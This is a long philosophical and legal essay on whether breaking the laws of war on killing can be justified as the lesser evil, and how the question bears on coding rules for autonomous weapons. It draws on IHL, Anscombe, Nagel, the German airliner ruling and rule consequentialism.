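# Lesser-Evil Exceptions to the Rules on Killing in War, and Whether Autonomous Weapons Can Follow Them

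## What are the rules on killing in war, and what is a lesser-evil exception?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, governs how states and armed groups may fight. A separate body of law governs whether a state may go to war. IHL allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, and attacks on military targets can be lawful even if they kill some civilians. But aiming an attack at civilians, torturing a prisoner, and killing a wounded enemy out of mercy are crimes whatever the reason, even if the act would save more lives than it took.

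Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether breaking the rules on killing in war is ever justified as the lesser evil. The disagreement now matters in practice because armed forces have weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A soldier can decide whether to make an exception when the moment arrives, but someone must decide in advance what such a weapon will do when following a rule would lead to far more deaths than breaking it.

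### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. According to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, it had 175 parties by June 2025, but the United States signed it and never ratified it.

In the text published by the United Nations, article 48 sets out the principle of distinction: the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 says that civilians "shall not be the object of attack" "in all circumstances". This is an unqualified rule, meaning that it forbids an act outright, with no weighing in individual cases. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose this protection while they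 do so. Crimes by the enemy do not remove the protection, because article 51 also bans reprisals against civilians.

Objects change status more easily than people do. Under article 52, an object becomes a military objective when its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A school with a mortar crew on the roof may well meet both conditions. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

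The principle of proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No article gives a ratio. The commander has to compare civilian deaths and injuries with a military gain, though the two have no common unit, based on what is foreseeable before the attack.

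Article 57 also requires precautions. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as possible, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. Philosophers discuss much of this as necessity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* distinguishes from proportionality with an example. Killing someone who threatens your life is proportionate, but it is unnecessary, and therefore wrong, if you could have stopped the attacker with a knockout blow.

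### Intended and foreseen deaths

These rules allow an attacker to bomb a munitions factory and kill ten civilians beside it, but forbid aiming a bomb at the same ten civilians. The usual moral defence of this difference is the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes deaths an agent intends from deaths the agent only foresees. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) sets out the political theorist Michael Walzer's version, from *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In Walzer's version, an attacker may cause foreseen civilian deaths only if the attacker does not intend them, does not use them as a means to the good result, keeps them in proportion to that result, and takes due care to avoid them.

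Leveringhaus illustrates the point with two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, while another bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that people nearby will die. If no civilians were harmed, the attack on the factory would still succeed, but the terror bombing would fail because it depends on their deaths. On a Kantian reading, only the terror bomber treats people merely as means.

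The doctrine is not in the Protocol, but the law draws nearly the same line. The doctrine also explains why many philosophers refuse to decide hard cases by counting deaths. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, few deontologists (who think duties and rights limit what one may do for the sake of good results) simply add up the harms on each side. They weigh each harm by whether the agent intended it and whether the agent is directly responsible for it.

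### When a killing needs an exception

Someone who defends a killing in war may be making one of three different claims, which people often confuse when arguing about hard cases.

One claim is that the killing was proportionate. The officer who orders the strike on the factory, expecting civilian deaths that are not excessive, weighs those deaths against the military gain. The rule requires this weighing, and the officer has followed the rule, so the strike is not an exception to it.

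Another claim is that the person killed was liable, meaning that they had lost their right not to be harmed and so were not wronged. On the account that Leveringhaus describes, people become liable by being responsible for an unjust threat. The standard example is a gunman firing into a crowd. Philosophers disagree about who is liable in war. Traditionalists hold that soldiers on both sides may kill each other, whatever they are fighting for. Revisionists reply that soldiers who fight for a wrongful aim can act rightly only by laying down their weapons, and they also question whether all civilians are immune from attack. This dispute is about who still has the right not to be killed, and neither side has to argue that the right can be overridden.

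A lesser-evil exception is permission to break an unqualified rule because keeping it would lead to much greater harm. In *The Laws of War and the “Lesser Evil”* (2010), the law professor Gabriella Blum gives the examples of torturing one prisoner to find a bomb, sending commandos disguised as civilians, using tear gas in battle, and deliberately attacking some civilians in order to save more. All of these are war crimes, and proving that the act saved thousands of lives would be no defence. Nor can a commander plead military necessity, because the drafters already weighed it when they wrote each rule. Blum concludes that "in many cases, the laws of war demand an excessive sacrifice of lives", and proposes a legal defence of humanitarian necessity. Absolutists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences of not doing them, would reject any such exception.

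Only this last claim raises the lesser-evil problem. An officer who orders a proportionate strike breaks no rule, and someone who kills a liable attacker wrongs nobody. A person who pleads lesser evil admits that the rule forbade the act, and usually that the victims had done nothing to lose their rights, but claims that the act was justified anyway.

A machine that allowed no exceptions would still need judgement to decide whether civilian harm was "excessive". Critics of autonomous weapons maintain that IHL calls for decisions that depend on facts and context, and that machines cannot make them. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), answers that the law requires such decisions less often than the critics assume, and that frightened, tired soldiers are poor at them anyway. Even if Heller is right about who judges better, somebody or something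 still has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage each time. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report of a group of government experts that met at the United Nations in September 2026 affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

### Weapons that select their own targets

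An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition depends on what the weapon does rather than how it looks, and some such weapons use no artificial intelligence, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. The operator may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when, or where. A person can remotely make every decision about a drone's targets and use of force, in which case the drone is not autonomous, even if it looks more futuristic than a ship's automatic gun.

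The UN experts adopted by consensus a similar definition, which covers any combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. The lawyer Aurel Sari, who quotes the wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), observes that the word "capable" makes the definition very broad, perhaps broad enough to include distant sensors that merely could feed data to a weapon. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), specified that a system still counts as autonomous when a human operator sets its target parameters. In practice, people always set some of these parameters. They write the target categories and prohibitions before the weapon is switched on, and any rule about airliners would have to be included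 in them.

Air defence is the oldest use of autonomous weapons. Navies have long relied on the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships against incoming missiles and can be set to fire by itself. Loitering munitions, a newer kind, circle over an area and then dive onto a target. Heller gives the Russian Lancet as an example but notes that a human normally supervises its missions, so it is unclear whether anyone has used it fully autonomously. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, so long as it can select and engage targets without further input. Engineers call a weapon with this kind of supervision "on the loop". If the operator takes each decision to fire, the weapon is "in the loop", and if no operator is involved after launch, it is "out of the loop".

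IHL already applies to all these weapons. No treaty deals with them specifically, and in November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument but did not commit to making it binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports.

### The captured airliner

Suppose that an autonomous air-defence system guards a city during a war between two states. Its software forbids it ever to fire on a civilian airliner. (Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a proposed software component that stops a weapon from using force in ways that break coded rules, could enforce such a rule.) Enemy combatants capture an airliner with 80 passengers and fly it toward a shelter holding 800 civilians. No fighter aircraft can reach it in time. If the system does not fire, the airliner will hit the shelter, killing everyone on board and everyone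 inside the shelter. If it fires, the passengers and their captors will die, but the people in the shelter will live.

The case is invented but realistic. Airliner hijackings such as those of 11 September 2001 were among the reasons experts wrote a manual on the law of air warfare, according to the *Harvard Manual presentation* (2025) from ISMLLW, a society of military lawyers.

That manual matters here because the Protocol covers the case only in part. Article 49 limits the Protocol's main rules for protecting civilians to warfare that may affect people or objects on land, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in its casebook. The shelter is on land, but the passengers are in the air, where article 57 sets a more general duty to take all reasonable precautions against civilian deaths. The manual, published by HPCR (2014), a Harvard research programme, is not binding,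 but it fills this gap with detailed rules.

An airliner is a civilian object, and an attacker must take particular care with it. If there is doubt about its status, it is presumed to be protected, and it does not lose that protection merely by straying into a no-fly zone. It may become a military objective if the enemy uses it "as a means of attack", as the captors are doing. Even then, HPCR allows an attack only if the aircraft cannot feasibly be diverted to land or brought under military control in some other way, the circumstances are grave enough, the attacker has taken all feasible precautions, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. An appropriate level of command should make the decision, and the attacker must give a warning first if there is time.

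On these facts, a commander could plausibly meet all of these requirements. The target is the aircraft, the captors are liable, and the passengers' deaths are incidental harm. Double effect also supports the strike, since the missile would stop the attack just as well if there were no passengers aboard. One doubt is that blowing up a full cabin seems very close to targeting the people inside, and philosophers have long worried about how closely a foreseen death can be tied to what is intended before it is no longer credible to call it unintended. The other doubt is legal. Proportionality weighs civilian harm against *military* advantage, and the 800 people in the shelter are civilians. The commander would have to argue that defeating an enemy attack is a military advantage in itself, whoever the attack would have killed. That seems a fair reading, though the treaty's wording does not settle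 it.

So the law may well permit the shot, with no exception to anything. The software forbids it. Whether anyone needs a lesser-evil exception depends on how somebody wrote the rule:

| Rule in the software | Does firing break it? | What the system must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Never fire on a civilian airliner | Yes | Whether the aircraft is an airliner |
| Fire only on military objectives, and only if civilian harm is not excessive | Probably not | Whether the captors' use has changed the aircraft's status, and whether 80 deaths are excessive |
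| Never fire if a civilian will die | Yes | Whether any civilian is on board |

Engineers have good reason to prefer the first wording. A system might apply it using a transponder signal and a radar track, whereas the second requires it to work out what the people in the cockpit intend. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) similarly proposes that a treaty limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The ICRC worries that a weapon could strike a civilian bus that carried troops for a day but has since gone back to carrying civilians. A captured airliner is a military objective only by use, so the proposal would bar any autonomous weapon from attacking it, though a human commander could still order the attack with another weapon. A rule that a machine can apply easily forbids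 some attacks the law allows, and each of those becomes a possible case for an exception.

Rewriting the software cannot resolve every case this way. Suppose the captors would turn back only if the defenders shelled the village where the captors' families live. The numbers could be just as lopsided, with 80 villagers killed and 880 people saved, but the defenders would now be attacking the villagers deliberately and using their deaths to make the captors turn back. Article 51 forbids that in all circumstances, so the defenders would need a lesser-evil exception to the law itself.

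## Why do some philosophers hold that the rules may never be broken?

An absolutist would refuse to shell the captors' village, however many lives the shelling would save. Absolutists can accept that 880 people will die because the defenders held their fire, and still hold that nobody may aim shells at 80 villagers. Most philosophers who argue this way are not pacifists. They think soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, so they have to explain why some other killing in war is absolutely wrong.

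### Murder and the innocent

Elizabeth Anscombe (1956) argued in *Mr. Truman's Degree* that anyone who deliberately kills innocent people in order to achieve something else commits murder, without exception, and that the ban on murder does not depend on any treaty. She was explaining why she had opposed Oxford University's honorary degree that year for Harry Truman, who as US president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By "innocent" she meant "not harming", so a reluctant conscript is a legitimate target, even asleep in camp, because of his role in the fighting. A farmer whose wheat feeds the army is not, and neither is a soldier who has surrendered.

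If "murder" simply meant wrongful killing, the ban on murder would be true but useless. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, draws on Anscombe's unpublished papers to show why she resisted this definition. The ban is supposed to guide people. You recognise that an act is of a certain kind, see that acts of that kind are murder, and stop. If you first had to work out whether the killing was justified, the word "murder" would add nothing. But Stuchlik also points out that some verdicts seem to need that prior judgement. People call a strike murder when it kills bystanders out of all proportion to the value of the target, and they have to judge the proportion first.

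Anscombe held that some acts should be ruled out without deliberation. She declined to argue with anyone who thought, in advance, that having an innocent person executed might be worth considering, because she took that thought as a sign of "a corrupt mind".

This position depends on the distinction between intended and foreseen deaths, as Anscombe (1961) explains in *War and Murder*. Suppose an innocent person will die unless you do something wicked. If foreseeing a death made you as answerable for it as choosing it, you would be a murderer whatever you did, and you could only weigh one evil against the other. Under the doctrine of double effect, you can refuse without being a murderer, because you foresee the death but don't intend it. But anyone who chooses a means intends it, so Anscombe ridiculed the bomber who privately "directs" his intention away from the people in the city below.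 For the same reason, defenders who shell the village to make the captors turn back intend the villagers' deaths.

### Why the victim's conduct matters

Anscombe's account identifies the forbidden act but leaves open why harmlessness should count for so much. Thomas Nagel offers an explanation in *War and Massacre* (1972), written during the Vietnam War. He argues that fighting is a relation between people, and that hostile treatment of anyone "must be justified in terms of something about that person". If a man is throwing grenades at you, you may machine-gun him, because your attack answers the threat he presents. You could also stop him by machine-gunning his wife and children nearby, since the shock would distract him long enough for you to capture him. But nothing about them justifies that, because you would be attacking them only as an easy way to get at him.

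The same principle limits what soldiers may do to one another. Weapons that disfigure or torture go beyond stopping the soldier and attack the human being, so Nagel condemns napalm whoever the target is.

Nagel connects the principle with what an attacker could say to the victim. A rescuer can tell someone left behind in a fire that there was no other way to save the rest, but a torturer has nothing comparable to say to a prisoner. "We need the names of your confederates" may justify the torture to the world at large, but not to the prisoner in particular. This is the least secure step in the argument, and Nagel admits that it needs more work. A utilitarian, who wants to produce the best total outcome, would offer the prisoner exactly that justification and expect a reasonable prisoner to accept it.

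Nagel and Anscombe both give reasons to doubt that double effect permits shooting down the captured airliner. Nagel describes an air attack on a village of a hundred people, twenty of them guerrillas. The attacker can say that the target was the area where the guerrillas were hiding, and that the other eighty people died as a side effect. Nagel thinks such redescriptions come too easily. He prefers to ask what the attacker did to people, and he thinks that whoever bombs the village slaughters the civilians in it. Anscombe likewise held that if you can hit your target only by attacking something that includes large numbers of innocent people, you cannot say that they died by accident, and your act is murder. Shooting down an airliner full of passengers looks very much like such an attack.

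### Kant and the separateness of persons

Immanuel Kant defended the proverb "let justice be done, though the world perish" in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), though in his milder rendering only the world's rogues perish. He took it to mean that those in power may not deny anyone their rights out of dislike for that person or sympathy for others. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he rejected the saying that one man should die rather than a whole people perish. This rests on his view that people have dignity and not a price. Something of equal value can replace a thing that has a price, but nothing can replace a person, so Kant would not accept that saving 800 lives in the shelter makes up for the loss of 80 in the village.

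John Rawls and Robert Nozick made a related argument from the separateness of persons. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarians balance losses against gains across a whole society the way one person does within their own life. Nozick added in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no larger being exists to enjoy the total benefit. A dental patient suffers now and benefits later, but if the defenders shell the village, the villagers suffer and other people benefit.

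This is a good reason not to treat a total as though it were somebody's good. But the people in the shelter are separate persons too, each with only one life. Separateness alone does not explain why the villagers' claim should take priority over theirs, so an absolutist must also rely on the difference between killing people and failing to save them. Separateness also does not show that the ban is absolute, and Nozick deliberately left open whether it holds when breaking it would prevent a catastrophe.

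### The German airliner ruling

In January 2003 an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities met his demands. Two years later, with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances indicated that someone would use it to kill people and shooting it down was the only way to prevent this. They first had to try warning and diverting the aircraft, and only the defence minister, or a minister standing in, could give the order.

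Six people challenged the provision, arguing that they flew often and might one day be on board. The German Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). One ground was the division of powers, because the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons to prevent such a disaster. The other concerned the passengers. The legal scholar Lepsius wrote that the ultimate question in the case was whether security concerns may override the lives of individuals.

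German constitutional law forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked aircraft cannot escape or influence what happens to them, and the hijackers already treat them as objects. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the state would do the same if it shot the aircraft down, because it would be deciding on its own whether the passengers live and killing them "as a means to save others".

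That last phrase is debatable, since the passengers' deaths do not help to save anyone. The court's objection seems broader than the one in double effect, because it applies whenever the state disposes of helpless people's lives, even where their deaths serve no purpose. It could therefore also count against an ordinary wartime strike that the attacker knows will kill bystanders.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the main arguments for shooting down a hijacked passenger plane. It called the idea that passengers consent by boarding an "entirely preposterous fiction". Against the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, the court said that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. It added that those making the decision on the ground usually cannot know that the passengers are doomed. A pilots' association had told the court that interceptor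 pilots can get only so close to a suspect aircraft, that what they learn is vague even in perfect weather, and that judgements about the hijackers' aims remain speculative until the end. The court accepted that the state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but said the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means.

The Federal Constitutional Court saw no dignity objection to shooting down an aircraft with only the attackers on board. It reasoned that they chose to attack and can turn away at any time, so by shooting them down the state holds them responsible for their own conduct. This reasoning is close to Nagel's principle and to the idea that attackers are liable.

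The Federal Constitutional Court limited its ruling to non-military incidents and to the use of armed forces outside a state of war. The ruling therefore does not settle the case of the captured airliner, whose captors are enemy combatants in a war between states. The court also left undecided whether citizens might have a duty to sacrifice their lives when an attack aims to destroy the state and its legal order. An attack on one shelter would hardly fit that description, even in wartime.

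If the same reasoning applied in war, it would forbid the defenders from firing while the 80 passengers were on board, but would let them fire if the captors were alone. The software's rule against ever firing on an airliner is therefore stricter than the court's reasoning, which is closer to the rule "never fire if a civilian will die."

The judges ruled only that parliament may not authorise such killings beforehand. They declined to say how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway. Code that permits the shot is more like the statute than a minister's decision on the day, because somebody writes it in advance for every airliner that fits the description.

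### The objection from catastrophe

Anscombe herself set out the standard objection to rules that may never be broken. Suppose you must either boil one baby or let a disaster strike a thousand people, or a million if a thousand is not enough. Would you still refuse, on principle, to boil the baby?

She did not deny that, given the conditions, the atomic bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives. She answered that the Allies had created those conditions themselves by insisting on unconditional surrender and ignoring Japan's wish to negotiate. This is a serious point about 1945 and many real emergencies, but it does not apply to the airliner case, where the defenders did nothing to bring about the choice.

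She also distrusted invented cases because they assume that only two courses are open, whereas in real life someone might stall or bluff. That is a fair warning, but the facts could still rule out every alternative, and people who program a weapon cannot rely on someone thinking of a way out at the time.

Nagel argues that the ban on murder cannot come from a wish for clean hands, because murder can stain someone's hands only if it is already wrong. He is answering the common complaint that absolutists care more about clean hands than about other people's lives. The ban also doesn't imply that murder is the worst thing that can happen, since that would justify one murder whenever it prevented two. Absolutism requires people to avoid committing murder at all costs, but not to prevent it at all costs. On this view, the captors, not the defenders, murder the people in the shelter.

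That reply explains the refusal but does not help the people in the shelter. Anscombe's Catholic faith gave her a further answer. She believed that people should calculate what is best only within God's commandments, knowing that the future is in God's hands. Someone without that faith has to accept that keeping the rule may end in disaster.

Nagel partly accepts this. He grants that when the reasons for breaking the ban are overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain, keeping to it may become impossible. But he holds that breaking it is still unjustified, writing, "It does not become all right." Every course open to the agent is then wrong. Many philosophers reject this view because they believe people can be obliged to do only what they are able to do, and here the agent cannot avoid doing wrong. Nagel replies that it would be naive to expect every moral problem to have a solution. Other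 philosophers set a level of catastrophe beyond which breaking the ban is justified.

### Acting on probabilities

Everyone in the examples so far has known the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* observes that much of ethics relies on thought experiments in which people know exactly what their actions will do. Air-defence crews rarely have that knowledge, and uncertainty creates a problem for absolutists that is unrelated to catastrophe.

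In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) argue that uncertainty poses a problem for an absolute ban on killing the innocent. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting the skier, but you do not know whether the skier means to kill them or has no idea they are there. Does the ban forbid the shot?

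If the ban forbids shooting whenever there is any chance of killing an innocent person, no soldier may ever shoot, because no soldier is ever completely sure. The ban would turn into pacifism. If it instead applies only when the soldier is certain that the victim is innocent, it would almost never apply, and a soldier who was 99% sure that a figure in a doorway was a harmless child would be allowed to fire.

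The obvious remedy is to set a limit somewhere between the two. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist theories can guide people under risk if they may ignore small enough chances of violating a duty. Say that the limit is 5%. An air-defence system detects two aircraft approaching, and for each one there is a 4% chance that it is an airliner full of innocent people and not a bomber. The two chances are independent. The rule allows a shot at the first aircraft, and it allows a shot at the second. The chance of shooting down at least one airliner by firing at both is

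1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784,

or nearly 8%, which is over the limit. So the system may fire at either aircraft but not at both, even though nothing about either aircraft has changed. With twenty such aircraft the chance rises to about 56%. A stricter limit has the same flaw. If it is 0.1% and each shot carries a 0.06% risk, two shots together carry about 0.12%.

An absolutist can reply that the rule applies to each act separately, and that two shots are two acts. But if one button launches both missiles, pressing it is a single act with a risk of nearly 8%, so the rule forbids it. A crew with two buttons may still launch the same missiles by pressing one after the other. It is hard to believe that the number of buttons determines whether launching both missiles is permissible.

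Counting the risk to each person works better. No passenger on either aircraft faces more than a 4% chance of being a victim, however many missiles the system launches. This fits Nagel's idea that an attacker must be able to justify an act to each person it affects. But the rule then no longer limits the total expected deaths. A commander could expose 10,000 people to a 4% risk each, and expect 400 of them to die, without breaking it.

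The limit could also apply to the whole series of shots. Once the first aircraft has turned out to be a bomber, its 4% no longer counts toward the limit, and the crew can start again from zero. This helps when the shots come one at a time and the results are known in between, but not when the crew fires a salvo.

A different answer, drawn from Anscombe's own theory, is to refuse to treat a risk of killing the innocent as a small amount of murder. If a man pours his wife a glass of petrol that he has every reason to think is gin, and she dies, then on Stuchlik's reconstruction her death is a tragic accident and not murder. The same would be true if a crew took every care and still mistook an airliner for a bomber. A careless crew would not be excused, because people are answerable for ignorance that they could and should have cured. This is probably the best reply available, and it avoids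 the arithmetic. But it leaves open how sure a crew must be before firing, and whether it may be less sure when more lives depend on the shot. The absolute rule does not settle either question, so somebody still has to weigh the risks.

A soldier may never have to put a number on these risks, but an autonomous weapon that estimates how likely an aircraft is to be an airliner needs a threshold in its software. If the threshold is 5%, a slight change in the radar signal that moves the estimate from 4.9% to 5.1% would decide whether the weapon fires. The same software may also run in many weapons for years. If each shot has a one in a thousand chance of killing innocent people, and the risks are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 5,000 shots will do so. If the weapons share a flaw, the risks are no longer independent, and many weapons could make the same error at once.

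The people who approve the software can do this calculation before they switch it on. They will then know that the software is almost certain to kill innocent people, though not whom or when. Anscombe thought that even a statistical certainty of killing innocent people did not make an attacker a murderer if the attacks were on military targets and the attacker took as much care as possible. But she added that being unscrupulous about the possibilities turns such killing into murder.

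## Can counting lives support a rule without exceptions?

Consequentialists judge acts or rules only by their outcomes. They would keep a ban on attacking civilians only if it left people better off, which in war mostly means fewer deaths. One objection to basing a rule without exceptions on outcomes is that breaking the rule will sometimes save lives. Some consequentialists defend strict rules of war anyway, because the people who decide whom to kill make mistakes.

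### Judging acts and judging rules

*Inconsistency and the theoretical commitments of Hooker's rule-consequentialism* gives the standard formulation of act consequentialism, which holds that an act is right if its overall results are at least as good for everyone affected as those of any alternative. Act consequentialists who knew all the facts would shoot down the captured airliner. They would also shell the captors' village if that was sure to make the captors turn back, because 80 deaths are better than 880. It would not matter to them that the defenders were aiming at the villagers.

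Act consequentialists still have a use for rules. A crew with two minutes to act cannot trace every consequence, so it helps to have a rule that usually gives the right answer. But act consequentialists treat the rule only as a guide, and they think anyone who can see that breaking it would do more good should break it.

Rule consequentialists judge acts by the set of rules that would have the best results. As Blum explains, this means considering the average and indirect effects of a rule permitting lesser-evil acts, not only what one such act would achieve. An act can therefore be wrong even though it would have had the best results.

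In *A rule-utilitarian defense of noncombatant immunity* (2010), the philosopher Stephen Nathanson argues that the immunity of civilians serves utilitarianism's goal. It puts most of the population off limits to deliberate attack, so far fewer people suffer if armies keep to it. Deriving a prohibition from utilitarianism may still seem odd because, as he explains in *Why utilitarian criticisms of noncombatant immunity are mistaken* (2012), the theory sets a goal, whereas civilian immunity limits how people may pursue their goals.

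### Brandt's book for officers

Richard Brandt's *Utilitarianism and the rules of war* was one of two papers by utilitarians published alongside Nagel's article on massacre in 1972. Brandt argued that the right rules of war are the ones that rational, impartial people would choose, and that such people would choose the rules with the best expected results for everyone.

Brandt restated the argument in a lecture at the US Military Academy, which Rains and McRee (1980) published in *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium*. In the argument, nations negotiate the rules of war at a conference. Each expects to fight a war some day, but none knows whether it will be stronger or weaker than its enemy, so none has reason to favour rules that suit the strong. They would also count enemy lives the same as their own. Some rules are easy to agree on. The philosopher William Shaw notes that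 Brandt supports bans on abusing prisoners and on harming civilians in occupied territory, because such acts contribute little or nothing to victory.

Brandt did not want officers to repeat this reasoning in battle. He thought a commander could hardly be expected to know decision theory or weigh long-run benefits and harms under fire, so "the officer must go by a book". The people who write the book have time and can ask specialists what usually happens in war.

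A critic in Philosoblog's *Brandt, Utilitarianism, and the Rules of War* (2008) objects that impartial people could accept many sets of rules that contradict one another. This seems right, because a nation that mainly fears the worst outcome might want stricter rules than one that looks only at the average outcome, and neither would be favouring itself. Brandt admitted that the argument from impartial choice to utilitarian rules would be "a long story".

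Brandt's method does not guarantee a rule without exceptions either. His own example came from a US Army manual, which barred commanders from using an atomic weapon if it would cause more than 5% civilian casualties, except in a great emergency. He did not endorse the figure, and he saw that somebody would have to judge what counted as an emergency. Whether the best rulebook includes an emergency exception depends on how well officers would use it.

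### Training and convention

The other utilitarian paper, Hare's (1972) *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, divides moral thinking into two levels. At the first, people need general principles that they can learn thoroughly and that form good character. At the second, they can reason about more specific principles for particular cases, and use this reasoning to select the general ones and settle conflicts between them. On this view, an army should train soldiers until they would not consider shelling a village, and people with time and good information should decide whether the principle against it deserves an exception.

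Shaw defends the same kind of training by arguing that soldiers who feel free to calculate will sometimes attack civilians when they should not. Training them never to calculate means they will miss the rare case in which an attack would have done more good, but Shaw thinks this is a much smaller danger.

Part of this argument applies only to people. A soldier who learns that killing civilians is sometimes right may become more willing to do it, but a coded exception does not change software in this way. Any consequentialist reason for engineers to leave the exception out must come from the mistakes the system would make and from how other people would react.

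George Mavrodes argued instead, in *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975), that the immunity of civilians is part of a convention that gives nations a morally better alternative to unrestricted war, not an independent moral rule. If nations agreed to settle their disputes by single combat between two champions, far fewer people would die, and a nation whose champion lost would do wrong if it then sent in its army. The champions would not have to be guiltier than anyone else. Similarly, confining the fighting to soldiers spares most of a nation's people, even though many conscripts are as innocent as any civilian.

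A duty that comes from a convention, like the duty to drive on the left in Britain, is real but depends on other people doing the same. If the enemy starts bombing cities, the convention may no longer hold, and the duty may end with it. The law is stricter and bans reprisals against civilians whatever the enemy has done. Rule consequentialists can be equally strict. Nathanson (2010), in *Is noncombatant immunity a “mere” convention?*, bases immunity on its role in reducing the suffering of war and denies that this makes it purely conventional. Brandt likewise held that a nation may have to follow the best rules even when others ignore them.

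### The charge of rule worship

Suppose that the defenders know for certain that shelling the village will make the captors turn back, and that nobody else will ever find out. A rule consequentialist may still forbid it. But the rule exists to save lives, and following it here would lose 800 of them. J. J. C. Smart, who defended act utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, called this kind of obedience "rule worship".

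Defenders of rules often reply that nobody in a war knows such things for certain, and that people who think they know are often wrong. That is a good reason to train soldiers to keep the rule, but it doesn't show that keeping it is right in the rare case where they do know. An act consequentialist can say that the army was right to train the soldier this way, that the soldier was wrong to hold fire, and that nobody should blame the soldier for it.

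Rajczi's *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* describes the complaint that rule consequentialists tacitly aim to maximise well-being and yet allow acts that fail to do so. Brad Hooker answers that they need no such aim, because they can accept the theory on the grounds that it fits and explains people's considered moral convictions. This removes the contradiction, but anyone who gives this answer can no longer claim to defend the rule purely by counting lives.

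One could instead write the exception into the rule, but it is hard to know where to stop. If a rule gains an exception every time breaking it would do more good, it ends up permitting exactly what act consequentialism permits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists this objection as collapse. Hooker adds a single overriding clause that tells people to prevent disasters, and accepts that the clause is vague (Woollard 2022, *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*). The clause doesn't settle whether 800 deaths in a shelter count as a disaster when the war may already have killed many thousands. A code that contains it is also not a code without exceptions.

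### When a ban saves more lives

The reply from human error depends on how often people make mistakes, so it can be put in numbers. Suppose that over many years airliners repeatedly approach a defended city in a suspicious way, off course or with a silent radio. Each such approach is an alarm, and most are harmless. The defenders can either never fire on an airliner or fire when they judge that it is attacking.

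If they fire on a harmless airliner, they make a false exception: they break the rule in the mistaken belief that a lesser evil justified it. If they hold fire during a real attack, they make a missed exception. Let

- p be the share of alarms that are real attacks,
- s the chance that the defenders recognise a real attack and fire,
- f the chance that they fire on a harmless airliner,
- L the lives that a right exception saves, and
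- K the lives that a false exception costs.

Compared with a ban, allowing exceptions saves p × s × L lives per alarm on average, and costs (1 − p) × f × K. Exceptions therefore pay only if

p × s × L > (1 − p) × f × K.

Missed exceptions do not count against allowing exceptions, because the same people would have died under a ban.

L has to be a net figure. Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* gives the example of a war that kills 10,000 civilians but removes a dictator who would have killed 100,000, a net saving of 90,000. The passengers on a captured airliner will die whether or not the defenders fire, so L is the full 800 people in the shelter. The 80 people on a harmless airliner would have lived, so K is 80.

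Suppose, for illustration, that one alarm in 10,000 is a real attack and that the defenders recognise 95% of real attacks. The left side is then 0.0001 × 0.95 × 800 = 0.076, and the right side is 0.9999 × f × 80, or about 80 × f. Allowing exceptions saves lives on balance only if f is below about 0.095%, or roughly one harmless airliner in 1,050.

Even with a 1% error rate, which most people would call good, defenders would fire on about 100 harmless airliners over 10,000 alarms and kill about 8,000 people. Fewer than one firing in a hundred would be right, and stopping the one real attack would save 760 people on average.

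Written as a ratio, the same condition requires the defenders to be about 1,000 times more likely to fire on a real attack than on a harmless airliner. The economist Ronald Heiner (1983), in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, used a similar "reliability condition" to explain why people who face uncertainty follow rigid rules instead of judging each case.

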